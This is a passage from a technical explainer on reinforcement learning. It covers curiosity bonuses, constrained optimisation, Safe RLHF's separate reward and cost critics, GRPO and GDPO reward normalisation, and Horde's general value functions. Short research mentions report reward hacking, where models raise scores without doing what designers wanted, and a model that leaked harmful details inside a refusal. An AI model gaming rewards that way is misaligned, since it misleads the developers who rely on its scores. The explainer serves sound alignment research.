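| Hallway, goal 30 cells away at the far end | 0.28 | −0.33 | 0.55 |
| Hallway, goal 30 cells away with 30 more cells behind it | 0.42 | −0.06 | 0.22 |

These are only three of eleven tasks, and the bonus helped in the shorter hallways. But they show why an agent that never had a bonus is an awkward baseline. In DeepSea that agent scored nothing, so the gap between it and the curious agent reflects what curiosity helped the agent find, not a leftover exploration habit. In the two long hallways, the curious agent did worse than the one without a bonus, and training on the curious agent's experience with only the task reward recovered much or all of the loss.

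Learning from another policy's experience can also fail. With Q-learning and the same bonus, the exploitation policy scored below zero in all six hallways. Schäfer and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift: the exploration policy's experience can differ too much from what the exploitation policy would do. Penalising the difference between the two policies made the returns steadier. This penalty is a reasonable remedy for unstable learning, but it would weaken a test for habits because it can pull the exploitation policy back towards the exploration policy.

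Mark and colleagues instead train a new policy from scratch at the end, using the task reward and all the experience the agent has collected. They use a pessimistic method, which avoids giving high values to actions that the data barely cover. In a small demonstration, an agent had to get round a wall to reach an apple. With a large bonus, the best policy for the mixed reward didn't head for the apple. The retrained policy found the shortest route, although no single trip in the data had followed it from start to finish.

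In two simulated walking tasks with rare rewards, the average success rate was 0% without a bonus, 27.5% with one and 73% after retraining with the bonus removed. Rewarded steps were also more frequent in the retrained policy's training, so removing the bonus may not explain the whole gap.

Their robot tasks include a better control. Retraining from scratch can improve a policy by itself, because networks sometimes overfit to their earliest experience. The researchers therefore retrained another policy from scratch but kept the bonus, frozen at its current level. It did substantially worse than the policy that learnt from the task reward alone, which is good evidence that the bonus itself was limiting the agent's performance. However, when they retrained on the same data with a standard method instead of the pessimistic one, the value estimates grew out of control and the resulting policy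 was useless, so a retrained policy can fail even when the experience contains a good solution.

*Individual Contributions as Intrinsic Exploration Scaffolds for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the separation to teams. Each agent's exploration policy learns from an intrinsic reward for its own contribution, while the exploitation policies keep the original task objective.

### Limiting the bonus during training

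Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, try to prevent curiosity from reducing task reward. Their agent maximises the mixed reward on the condition that it earns as much task reward as the best task-only policy would. That amount isn't known in advance, so the agent also trains a task-only policy and uses it as the benchmark.

A nonnegative multiplier α enforces the condition by changing the reward to (1 + α)e + i, where e is the task reward and i is the intrinsic reward. The multiplier rises when the mixed policy earns less task reward than the benchmark and falls when it earns more.

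In the example, the exit at m has a value of 5(1 + α), against 6 for the room, so the agent takes the exit once α exceeds 0.2. The value of a at s then becomes 4.5(1 + α), which is higher than 3(1 + α) for b. Both decisions change because the agent keeps learning as the weight changes. Removing the curiosity value after training changes the weight but leaves the old task values unchanged.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 61 Atari games and estimated the probability that one agent would outscore another across them. Random Network Distillation had a 0.49 probability of outscoring the same learner without a bonus, which is about even. Adding the constraint raised this to 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.67). The constrained agent also had a 0.59 probability of outscoring one whose bonus faded on a fixed schedule. In most games α rose during training, as one would expect if exploration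 becomes less useful. In Carnival, α fell late in training and the score jumped, so a fixed schedule could remove the bonus while the agent still needs it.

The condition covers only the amount of task reward. If two routes earn the same task reward, the agent can still prefer the more novel one. A score that matches the task-only benchmark therefore doesn't show that the exploration habits are gone.

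## What do separate reward and cost critics add when language models are fine-tuned?

Chen and colleagues used an adjustable multiplier to stop curiosity from reducing their agent's task reward. Developers of language models can use the same method to balance helpfulness against harm, with a separate critic for each.

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When developers fine-tune it by reinforcement learning, the state is the prompt plus the answer so far, the action is the next token, and the language model is the policy. A reward model, a second network trained on human judgements, scores the finished answer. In the standard setup that *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes, only the last token receives this score, and the discount is 1. The critic predicts the final score from a partial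 answer. The reward model stays frozen, but the critic must keep learning because the score depends on how the current policy would finish the answer. Developers also subtract a small penalty at each token for drifting from a reference copy of the language model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the critic's prediction includes this penalty too.

### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

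To say which of two answers is better overall, a person must weigh harm against help. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, instead asked crowdworkers to judge the two separately. The crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe or harmful, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, privacy violations and self-harm. They then ranked pairs of answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A detailed answer to a dangerous question could rank higher for helpfulness but lower for harmlessness. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

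The reward model R is trained on the helpfulness rankings. It models the probability that a person prefers answer y to answer y′ as σ(R(y) − R(y′)), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to every score would leave these probabilities unchanged. That's fine for a score to maximise, but a limit on harm needs a score whose zero point has a definite meaning.

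The cost model C therefore learns from the safety labels as well as the harmlessness rankings. If y is the more harmful answer of a pair, the cost model minimises

−log σ(C(y) − C(y′)) − log σ(s·C(y)) − log σ(s′·C(y′))

where s and s′ are +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term ranks the pair. The other two push harmful answers above zero and safe answers below it, as if the crowdworkers had compared each one with an imaginary answer exactly on the borderline.

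### How the multiplier sets the trade-off

Ideally, the language model would maximise R while keeping C at or below zero for every answer. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee, so they limited the average cost:

maximise J_R = E[R], subject to J_C = E[C] + d ≤ 0

They set d to 0 in the first round of training and to 3 in the next two, so the average cost in those later rounds had to be −3 or lower. A limit on the average allows very safe answers to offset harmful ones. For example, nine answers with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of 10 have an average cost of −3.5, which meets the limit.

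A Lagrange multiplier λ turns the limit into a penalty. The policy maximises J_R − λJ_C, and after each policy update the multiplier changes according to

ln λ ← ln λ + αλJ_C

where α is a learning rate. Suppose λ is 1, α is 0.04 and the limit is −3. If the average cost is −1, J_C is 2 and λ rises to 1.083. If the average cost is −5, J_C is −2 and λ falls to 0.923. Safety therefore gets more weight while the model breaks the limit and less once it has some room to spare.

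One critic predicts the final reward and the other the final cost. PPO turns each critic's errors into an advantage, A_R for reward and A_C for cost, and the policy learns from

A = (A_R − λA_C)/(1 + λ)

Dai and colleagues compute a PPO loss for each advantage and then combine the losses. This has the same effect as combining the advantages first, except where PPO clips an update to keep it small. They divide the combined loss by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier λ doesn't make the updates larger.

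The drift penalty belongs to neither helpfulness nor harm. Dai and colleagues subtract half of it from the reward and add the other half to the cost. If β is the full weight, the combined weight is (β/2 + λβ/2)/(1 + λ) = β/2, whatever the value of λ. But the cost critic's prediction then includes half of the drift penalty as well as harm.

### One token at two values of the multiplier

A user asks how to open a locked car without the key, and the answer so far is "You can". The reward critic predicts a final reward of 2, and the cost critic predicts a final cost of −1. The next token could be "wedge", which leads to instructions for forcing the door, or "call", which leads to advice to call a locksmith.

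No reward arrives until the last token and the discount is 1, so the temporal-difference error is the change in the prediction, as *TPPO* (2026) notes for this setting. The table uses that change as the advantage and omits the drift penalty.

| Next token | Predicted reward | Predicted cost | A_R | A_C | A at λ = 0.5 | A at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wedge | 2 → 3.2 | −1 → −0.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.53 | −0.13 |
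| call | 2 → 1.7 | −1 → −1.6 | −0.3 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.30 |

Training makes "wedge" more likely when λ is 0.5, but when λ is 2 it makes "wedge" less likely and "call" more likely. The sign for "wedge" changes at λ = 1.5, where 0.8λ equals 1.2. The critic still predicts a cost below zero, which means safe, for the answer that starts with "wedge". But the multiplier penalises any rise in expected cost, even if the cost stays below zero.

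As with curiosity, the critics keep the two sources separate, but the policy receives only the combined advantage.

### What the 2023 experiments found

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small language model that gave safe and harmful answers in roughly equal numbers. In each of three training rounds, they collected new answers and labels, trained new reward and cost models, and fine-tuned the language model again. Before the second and third rounds, they also searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training set.

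Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. The model's Elo rating, a score based on head-to-head wins, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness when humans compared the answers, and by 245 and 268 when GPT-4 did. These gains are large, but they reflect the whole procedure, including three rounds of new data, and were measured on a model that is small and old by current standards.

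*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the two advantages and the multiplier update to models that also take images. Other researchers have changed the limit on average cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one method that requires the limit to hold with high confidence and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs.

A common complaint is that the procedure is complicated. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) calls it more complex and less stable than ordinary fine-tuning from human feedback. SafeDPO replaces the reinforcement learning with supervised learning. LARA, the 2026 paper's method, leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates text.

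### Would one critic do the same job?

A developer could calculate R − λC first and train one critic on the result. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes Safe RLHF as PPO on a single combined reward. If the critics are exact, separate reward and cost critics give the same result as one combined critic. Both evaluate the same policy, so the reward value minus λ times the cost value equals the combined value.

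A second critic can therefore affect training only because critics make mistakes and λ changes. At "You can", raising λ from 0.5 to 2 raises the combined value from 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 to 2 + 2 = 4. A single critic would have to relearn this value, while separate critics need only a new weight. But λ usually changes gradually. The earlier update from 1 to 1.083 raises the combined value from 3 to 3.083, and a single critic could probably track that change.

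Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with training on reward minus weighted cost, R − νC, using seven fixed weights ν from 0.01 to 100. High and low weights improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still gained less than Safe RLHF in GPT-4 evaluations. These results are evidence for using an adjustable weight, but they provide little evidence about the second critic because the paper doesn't report how many critics the fixed-weight runs used.

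The Safe RLHF paper also reports results for a model trained conventionally, on single overall preferences. It became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than with Safe RLHF. Because the two methods differ in their labels, scoring models and use of the multiplier, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them.

### How much memory does the second critic need?

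Ordinary PPO fine-tuning keeps four networks in memory: the policy, the critic, the reward model and the reference copy. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates 18 bytes per parameter for each network being trained and 2 bytes for each frozen one. Training takes more memory because the computer must also store gradients and the optimiser's running averages. Safe RLHF adds a frozen cost model and a cost critic. The first row of the table is the survey's estimate, and the others extend it, assuming that every network has 7 billion parameters.

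| Arrangement | Networks | Bytes per parameter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, one critic | 4 | 40 | 280 GB |
| Reward and cost models, one critic for the combined score | 5 | 42 | 294 GB |
| Reward and cost models, two critics | 6 | 60 | 420 GB |
| Reward and cost models, one critic network with two value heads | 5 | 42 | 294 GB |
| Reward and cost models, two value heads on the policy network | 4 | 24 | 168 GB |

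These totals leave out the memory for processing the text. The second critic accounts for 126 of the 140 GB that Safe RLHF adds, and nearly all of that is used by a second backbone, the large shared part of a network that processes the text. The value head on top can be tiny. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as one weight for each number in the backbone's output, plus a constant. With an output of 4,096 numbers, a typical width for a model of this size, the head has 4,097 parameters.

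*One Model for All* (2026) takes advantage of this by adding a small value head for each reward to Llama 2-7B. The training fits on one 48 GB graphics card, partly because the method also stores weights in 8 bits and trains only small add-on matrices. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts several reward heads on one backbone, which can save memory for the scoring models in the same way.

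A full-size critic may not be more accurate. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) predicts value from the policy's internal activity and reports a higher score in mathematical reasoning than PPO with a separate critic as large as the policy. But that method predicts only one value, and several heads on a shared backbone can interfere with one another, as MacGlashan and colleagues found with their simulated robots.

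### The closest test comes from image generation

None of the language-model experiments described here changes only the number of critics or value heads. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) made such a comparison in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, but for a model that generates images by removing noise in steps. The model receives a reward only for the finished image, so scoring a half-finished image is similar to scoring a partial answer.

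The researchers used three equally weighted rewards: how well the image matched the prompt, how much people would probably like it, and whether it contained the right objects in the right arrangement. One version had a value head for each reward on a shared backbone, and the other had a single head for all three. The version with separate heads scored 0.290 for matching the prompt, compared with 0.280 for the single head. It scored 0.344 compared with 0.314 for predicted preference, and 0.499 compared with 0.424 for objects and their arrangement.

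Liang and colleagues attribute the gain to the rewards' different scales, which a single head has to fit at once. This explanation is plausible and agrees with the curiosity experiments, in which separate values helped most when the rewards were very different. However, the comparison gives only one score per setting and no spread across repeated runs, so some of the gap could be chance.

With a larger image model, their critic scored much higher on objects than a method with no critic (0.924 against 0.771), but lower on predicted preference (0.313 against 0.339).

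### Splitting the rewards without a critic

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which is now widely used, has no critic. The language model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up before calculating the advantage.

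*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding rewards together before normalising them discards information. Suppose a group has two answers, scored on two rewards that are each worth 0 or 1. If the first answer gets neither reward and the second gets one, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second answer gets both rewards, the advantages are the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. GDPO normalises each reward separately and then adds the results, so the second answer's advantage is 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for both. It then rescales the advantages across the whole batch to keep the updates from growing as developers add more rewards.

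Adding the rewards before normalising them also lets the reward that varies most dominate the advantage. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reports that this can lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the designer wanted, and reweights each reward by its variance. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) brings back Lagrange multipliers without a critic. It also normalises each component before applying the multipliers, because normalising afterwards would change the relative weights they set.

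Normalising each reward separately can still give the same advantage to answers with different rewards. For example, three answers might earn 1, 1 and 0 on the first reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the second. All the totals are 1, so GRPO gives each answer an advantage of 0. GDPO gives the answers advantages of 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 on the first reward and the opposite on the second. With equal weights these cancel, and the policy still learns nothing from the group. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO gives non-zero advantages here, which is true of each reward alone but not of the equally weighted sum. Unequal weights would separate the answers in both GDPO and GRPO.

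Normalising also changes the effect of a weight. If one answer in a group of 16 fails a safety check, its advantage on that check is −3.75. If eight fail, each gets −0.97. The same failure counts almost four times as much when it's rare, which a developer may or may not want.

GDPO usually did better than GRPO, though not always by much, and GRPO was slightly ahead on a few benchmarks. On a tool-use benchmark, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO over five runs. It used the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Another small model had to solve competition mathematics problems in under 4,000 tokens. On the AIME, a hard school competition, it solved 29.4% of problems with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, and it broke the length limit less often with GDPO. Before this training it had solved 29.8%, but 91.5% of its answers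 were over the limit.

Cutting the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.5 made little difference to how often a larger model exceeded the length limit, because the length reward was much easier to earn than the correctness reward. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better.

These experiments compare two ways of normalising rewards, neither of which uses a critic, so they don't show whether GDPO would beat PPO with a value head for each reward. GRPO and GDPO both give every token in an answer the same advantage. GDPO keeps the rewards separate until the last step of its calculation, but it makes no prediction for a partial answer. In the locked-car example, it could show that a finished answer scored well for help and badly for harm, but not that the expected cost rose at "wedge".

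### The source is a scoring model

In the maze, the treasure component is a reward given when the agent reaches the treasure, whereas the cost component in Safe RLHF is the output of a network trained on people's labels. When the cost critic's output rises, it predicts that the cost model will give the finished answer a higher score, but it doesn't identify which feature of the answer will lead to that score.

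The cost model combines all 14 categories of harm, so a cost of 3 could come from hate speech or from advice on theft. It also gives the whole answer a single score. One of Dai and colleagues' earlier models refused to answer a question about weapons but included harmful details in its refusal. A high cost for that answer wouldn't show whether the problem was the topic, the refusal or the details. Tracking the cost critic's estimates token by token could show where the expected cost rose, but the rise might come from a word that often appears in harmful answers.

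The cost model can also be wrong. In the last round, it agreed with the crowdworkers' safe or harmful labels 86% of the time and with their rankings 74% of the time. A perfect cost critic would predict the cost model's scores, including the mistaken ones. Similarly, if the reward model had learnt to favour long answers, the reward critic's prediction would rise as an answer grew longer, and a developer would probably interpret the rise as greater expected helpfulness.

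*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) formally defines this kind of mismatch. A measured reward is hackable if one policy can score higher than another on it but lower on the reward the designer wants. Splitting the measured reward in two doesn't prevent this, because each part can be hackable.

The reward and cost scores carry different information. *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier project with the same kind of labels, found no significant correlation between the helpfulness score and the safety label. But one feature of a response can affect both scores. For example, refusing a dangerous request usually lowers both the cost and the reward, and neither critic's output shows that the changes share a cause.

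Developers learn more from knowing the source of a reward when that reward is a simple rule. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the length reward is 1 if the answer has at most 4,000 tokens and 0 otherwise, so a developer knows exactly which feature of the answer earned it. With learned scoring models, developers could get some of this information by training a separate cost model and value head for each category of harm. The extra heads would add little computation, but each category would need enough labels of its own.

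## What is a general value function, and how does Horde learn many at once?

A value head for each category of harm would still predict a score that someone designed as a reward or penalty, but temporal-difference learning works on any number that an agent can measure at every step, such as a light reading, the speed of a wheel, or a constant 1 that counts the steps. A general value function (GVF) is a value function for any such signal, under any policy and with any stopping rule. In *Horde*, Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011) defined GVFs in this form and built an architecture that lets a robot learn many at once from whatever it is doing.

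### From a plain question to four functions

Four question functions specify a GVF:

- The target policy π(s, a) gives the probability of each action in each state, and so fixes the behaviour that the prediction assumes.
- The termination function γ(s) gives the probability that the prediction continues when the agent arrives in state s. The prediction ends there with probability 1 − γ(s).
- The signal r(s) is the number to add at each step.
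- The terminal signal z(s) is a number to add once, if the prediction ends in s.

If the prediction ends at time T, the return is

Gₜ = r(Sₜ₊₁) + … + r(S_T) + z(S_T)

and the GVF q(s, a; π, γ, r, z) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π until the prediction ends.

The sum contains no discount because the termination function replaces it. A discount of 0.9 is equivalent to a 10% chance of ending each time the agent arrives at a state. At K in the maze, the step to the door adds −1. The prediction then has a 90% chance of continuing to the treasure, which adds 9, so the expected total is −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1, as before.

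A prediction can end without interrupting events in the world. Sutton and colleagues give the example of a racer's spouse, who cares about when the racer will be home for dinner rather than when the race will end. The same race can provide data for both predictions.

| Question | Target policy | Signal at each step | Ends when | Terminal signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long until the robot reaches an obstacle if it drives forward? | Always drive forward | 1 | The front proximity sensor passes a threshold | 0 |
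| How much energy will it take to return to the charging dock? | A docking policy | Energy used | The robot docks or runs out of time | 0 |
| Will the robot manage to dock if it tries? | A docking policy | 0 | The robot docks or runs out of time | 1 if docked, otherwise 0 |
| How many more moves will this game last? | The player's policy | 1 | The game ends | 0 |

The docking questions come from *Scaling-Up Knowledge for a Cognizant Robot* (Degris and Modayil, 2012), and the other two come from Sutton and colleagues. In the first row, γ is 1 until the sensor reading passes the threshold and 0 after that, so the return is 4 if the reading passes it on the fourth step. This prediction is strictly about the sensor reading. A black wall might reflect too little infrared light to push the reading past the threshold, and the robot could hit the wall while γ was still 1.

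Later work often uses three functions instead of four. *GQ(λ) Quick Reference and Implementation Guide* (White and Sutton, 2017) combines the terminal signal with the ordinary one by adding (1 − γ(s′))z(s′) to the signal for arriving in s′. *Examining the Use of Temporal-Difference Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta* (Günther, Ady and colleagues, 2019) lists a policy, a discount and a "cumulant", which is now the usual name for the signal.

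The question functions determine the correct answer, and the answer functions determine how the agent estimates it. In Horde, the answer functions are the features that describe the state and action, the behaviour policy that generates the data, and a trace-decay rate λ that controls how far back in time each error is applied. Changing the features can make the estimate more or less accurate, but the question stays the same unless a question function such as γ changes.

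### How do the demons share one robot?

Horde gives each GVF its own small learner, called a demon. Each demon has a list of weights θ, and its prediction is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight:

q̂(s, a) = θᵀφ(s, a)

In the robot experiments, almost all the features φ were binary. The researchers divided each sensor's range into intervals, often in several overlapping sets, and a feature was 1 when the current reading fell in its interval. All the demons used the same features and learnt from the same behaviour, but each had its own weights and its own question.

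A robot can follow only one policy at a time, but each demon may have a different target policy. An on-policy learner could use only the rare stretches of experience in which the robot happened to follow the target policy to the end of the prediction. Off-policy learning can use shorter snippets, so one forward step during aimless wandering can inform every demon whose target policy might have taken that step.

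A prediction demon estimates what will happen under a given policy. A control demon's target policy always takes the action that the demon estimates highest, so the demon learns how to make its signal large. Q-learning uses the same rule with a different reward.

A prediction demon can use a control demon's policy in its question. For example, one demon may learn to follow a wall, and another may predict whether the light sensor will read high when the wall ends. A demon can also use another demon's answer as its signal. Sutton and colleagues suggest a demon that learns the concept "near an obstacle", defined as the chance of a bump within a few seconds of random movement. A second demon can then use that estimate as its terminal signal to predict whether the robot will be near an obstacle at the end of the wall, though its prediction can't be much better than the estimate.

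### One GQ(λ) update, step by step

Horde's demons learn with GQ(λ), which Maei and Sutton (2010, *GQ(lambda)*) present as an extension of Q-learning. Besides θ, each demon keeps a second list of weights, w, and an eligibility trace, e, which records how much of the next correction each recently active feature should receive.

Suppose a demon predicts how many steps the robot can drive forward before it reaches an obstacle. The robot drives forward only half the time. Its distance from the obstacle is far, middle or near, and each pair of distance and action has its own feature. The current estimates for driving forward are 20 steps from far, 15 from middle and 10 from near. The robot started at far, drove forward to middle, and now drives forward again to near. Let λ be 0.4 and the main step size α be 0.1.

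**The trace.** The demon fades the old trace and adds the features that are active now:

eₜ = φ(Sₜ, Aₜ) + γ(Sₜ)λρₜeₜ₋₁, where ρₜ = π(Sₜ, Aₜ)/b(Sₜ, Aₜ)

Here b is the behaviour policy, which the robot follows. The target policy drives forward with probability 1 and b does so with probability 0.5, so ρ is 1 / 0.5 = 2. The trace is 1 for the middle distance and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for far away. If the robot had reversed, ρ would be 0 and so would the trace for far away, because later events would no longer show what happens if the robot keeps driving forward from there.

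**The error.** The demon averages the next state's features over the actions that the target policy would take. Call this average φ̄. The temporal-difference error is then

δ = r + (1 − γ)z + γθᵀφ̄ − θᵀφ(Sₜ, Aₜ)

with r, γ and z evaluated in the new state. Here it is 1 + 0 + 10 − 15 = −4. The 10 is the estimate for driving forward from nearby, even if the robot's next action turns out to be reverse.

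**The main weights.** The demon applies

θ ← θ + α[δe − γ(1 − λ)(wᵀe)φ̄]

The first term lowers the middle estimate from 15 to 14.6 and the far one from 20 to 19.68. θ also produced the 10 in the target, and the second term corrects for that. Ordinary temporal-difference learning omits this correction, so its weights can grow without limit when features are shared and the data are off-policy.

The demon updates its second weight vector, w, by w ← w + α_w[δe − (wᵀφ)φ], where φ is short for φ(Sₜ, Aₜ), so that w learns roughly what error to expect from each feature. At the start w is zero, so the correction has no effect. If wᵀe were −0.5, the correction would raise the estimate for nearby by 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.03, which would narrow the gap between the prediction and its target by raising the target.

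For control demons, the target policy in these formulas is the greedy policy, which changes as θ changes. White and Sutton note that this generalises Greedy-GQ, a method for learning to act that Maei, Szepesvári and colleagues developed for linear features in *Toward Off-Policy Learning Control with Function Approximation*.

### What did the Critterbot learn?

Sutton and colleagues tested Horde on the Critterbot, a comma-shaped robot with three wheels that let it move in any direction. Its sensors are awkward to model by hand. For instance, the magnetometer may respond to data servers in the next room.

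In the first experiment, the robot cycled between driving towards a wall, reversing and resting, in steps of about 30 milliseconds. One demon predicted the time to the obstacle from the front proximity sensor, and its predictions closely matched the number of steps the robot then took. In the second, the robot alternated between spinning at full speed and resting, and a demon predicted how long a wheel would take to stop. The researchers moved the robot from carpet to a stand that held it in the air, and then to a wood floor. The demon adapted to each change by relearning the stopping time. Its only features were eight ranges of wheel speed, which didn't identify the surface, so it couldn't keep a separate prediction for each one.

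These experiments each had one demon, so they test GVFs but not parallel learning. The third experiment trained eight control demons together, each learning to maximise a different sensor reading. The robot turned left, turned right or stopped at random, favouring its last action, for 100,000 steps of about a tenth of a second each. Periodically, the researchers switched learning off and let each demon control the robot for 250 steps, ten times from each of three starting angles. All eight learnt nearly optimal behaviour. The wheel-speed demon kept the robot spinning, and a demon for one of the proximity sensors turned the robot to face the correct way and then stopped it.

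One demon that controlled the robot while it learnt needed about 25,000 steps to become similarly good. Training eight demons this way, one after another, would take about 200,000 steps, so parallel learning halved the robot's time. With fewer than four demons, parallel learning would have been slower. The saving would grow with more demons, but only if random turning gave each of them enough relevant experience. In this task, the robot could reach almost any useful position with a short spin.

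The last experiment allowed much more varied movement. The robot chose at random among 27 combinations of wheel speeds for 61,200 steps, or about eight and a half hours, in a pen with a bright light on one side. A control demon then learnt from two passes through the recording to maximise the front light sensor's reading. When the researchers placed the robot in the middle of the pen facing away from the light, it typically turned and drove straight to it. Over seven pairs of runs, the light readings were much higher than under random behaviour. Random behaviour is a weak baseline, but the researchers were testing whether the demon could learn to drive to the light when the robot had never practised doing so.

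The researchers acknowledge that they only suggested how a robot would use such predictions. Günther and colleagues list later uses in laser welding and artificial limbs. They also describe a robot that predicted collisions and responded with an evasive action its designers had fixed in advance.

### Why don't these values explain the agent's own value?

In the eight-demon experiment, the robot turned at random, so there was no value function behind its behavior to explain. Adding up the demons' values wouldn't give the value of anything the robot could do either, because the values were for incompatible behaviors. One was for turning and stopping, and another was for spinning continuously.

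A set of Horde's demons is a decomposed critic if its designer fixes three things that Horde leaves open. Every target policy must be the policy that the agent's own value assumes. The weighted signals must add up to the agent's reward at every step, including any terminal reward. Every termination function must match the agent's discount. The proof of additivity for component values then applies, so the demons' weighted values add up to the agent's value.

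In the maze, where the value of S is 5.39, breaking any one of these conditions gives the wrong total:

| Demons at S | Treasure | Coin | Energy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions met | 8.1 | 0 | −2.71 | 5.39 |
| The coin demon's target policy goes left | 8.1 | 2 | −2.71 | 7.39 |
| No demon for energy | 8.1 | 0 | – | 8.1 |
| The treasure demon doesn't discount | 10 | 0 | −2.71 | 7.29 |

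Every number in the second row is a correct answer to some question about the maze. The row's only fault is that it doesn't explain why S has a value of 5.39.

With the policy and the discount fixed, the signals can also be visits instead of rewards. This is in effect how Yau and colleagues keep their tally of future states. For each pair of state and action, they store a map H of the discounted number of times the agent expects to pass through every other pair, and they update it alongside Q:

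H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1ₛ,ₐ + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

Here 1ₛ,ₐ is a map with a single 1 at the current pair, and a* is the best next action according to Q. At K, the map has 1 for leaving K and 0.9 for leaving D. Weighting the rewards of −1 and 9 by these entries gives 1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1. If a tunnel replaced the door, the 0.9 would appear at the tunnel, so the map distinguishes two futures that the treasure and energy values can't. Yau and colleagues prove that the map and Q agree after every update if both are tables that start at zero. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, and the maps need a large table, with N² numbers for N pairs.

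### Predictions that the agent uses to choose

In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) object to explaining an agent's choices with GVFs that merely run beside it, because even accurate predictions about the agent's own policy may have played no part in those choices. In their design, one network predicts GVFs for meaningful features under the agent's own greedy policy, and a second network, the combining function, turns these predictions into the action values that the agent uses to choose. A decomposed critic is the special case in which the features are reward components and the combining function is a known weighted sum.

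Because the agent learns the combining function, the features need not add up to the reward, and their discount may differ from the agent's. But subtracting one action's predictions from another's no longer shows how much each feature contributes to a preference. Suppose the combining function multiplies predicted phone service by the predicted chance of staying airborne. Recharging gives 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 and staying put gives 8 × 0.5 = 4. Lin and colleagues use integrated gradients, which average the slope of the combining function along a straight line from the rejected action's predictions to the chosen one's. The average slope is 0.7 for service and 7 for the chance of staying airborne. Recharging loses 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 for service and gains 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 for the chance of staying airborne, a net gain of 1.4 that equals the difference between the two actions' values.

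In Lunar Lander and a pole-balancing task, these agents did as well as ordinary deep Q-networks over ten training runs. In a strategy game with 17 features, they won almost every game against the opponent they had trained on, and the errors in their GVFs were small by the end of training. Against a new opponent, one agent lost a base that it had the resources to defend. Its predictions accurately explained its choice but were wrong about the game, because the agent expected too much from attacking in the other half of the map. Lin and colleagues think it had never lost to that kind of attack in training.

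### Is an accurate prediction knowledge?

Sutton and colleagues proposed GVFs as a way to represent knowledge of the world in general, not just values, because a robot can check a prediction against its own experience. Degris and Modayil point out that this has a practical use. A manufacturer can calibrate a distance sensor in a laboratory but can't foresee every wall colour and material the robot will meet, so it helps if the robot can correct itself by predicting its own readings.

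*Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)* (Ring, 2021) defends the strongest version, the predictive knowledge hypothesis. It holds that all knowledge reduces to predictions about one's own sensations and actions. For example, knowing that your keys are in your pocket is predicting that you will feel them if you put your hand in. Ring contrasts this with CYC, a huge hand-built database that had no experience of lifting things. Visitors to its website were asked to confirm that most canes are heavier than most bed pillows. As a thought experiment, Ring also describes how an agent could start from pixels and touch and build twelve layers of predictions, up to rooms and floor plans.

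Kearney and Pilarski (2019), in *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, reply that accuracy isn't enough to make a prediction knowledge. They use a philosophical puzzle about a driver who looks at a real barn in a district full of painted fakes. The driver correctly takes it for a barn, but whether the driver is reliable depends on which barns are counted. A GVF's accuracy similarly depends on which states are counted, and no fact about the world determines that choice. Sutton and colleagues' definition measures error over "some distribution of state–action pairs" without specifying one.

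Kearney and Pilarski show that a less useful prediction can have lower error, using two predictions of a robot arm's elbow angle. One rises before the angle does, while the other only copies the current angle yet has the lower error. In a simpler case, a robot touches a wall once in 100 steps, for ten steps in a row, and a demon must predict touch one step ahead. A copy of the current reading is wrong by 1 at two steps, when contact begins and when it ends, which is exactly when a warning would be useful. Its total error is only 2, while a prediction that anticipates both changes but is always off by 0.2 has a total error of 20.

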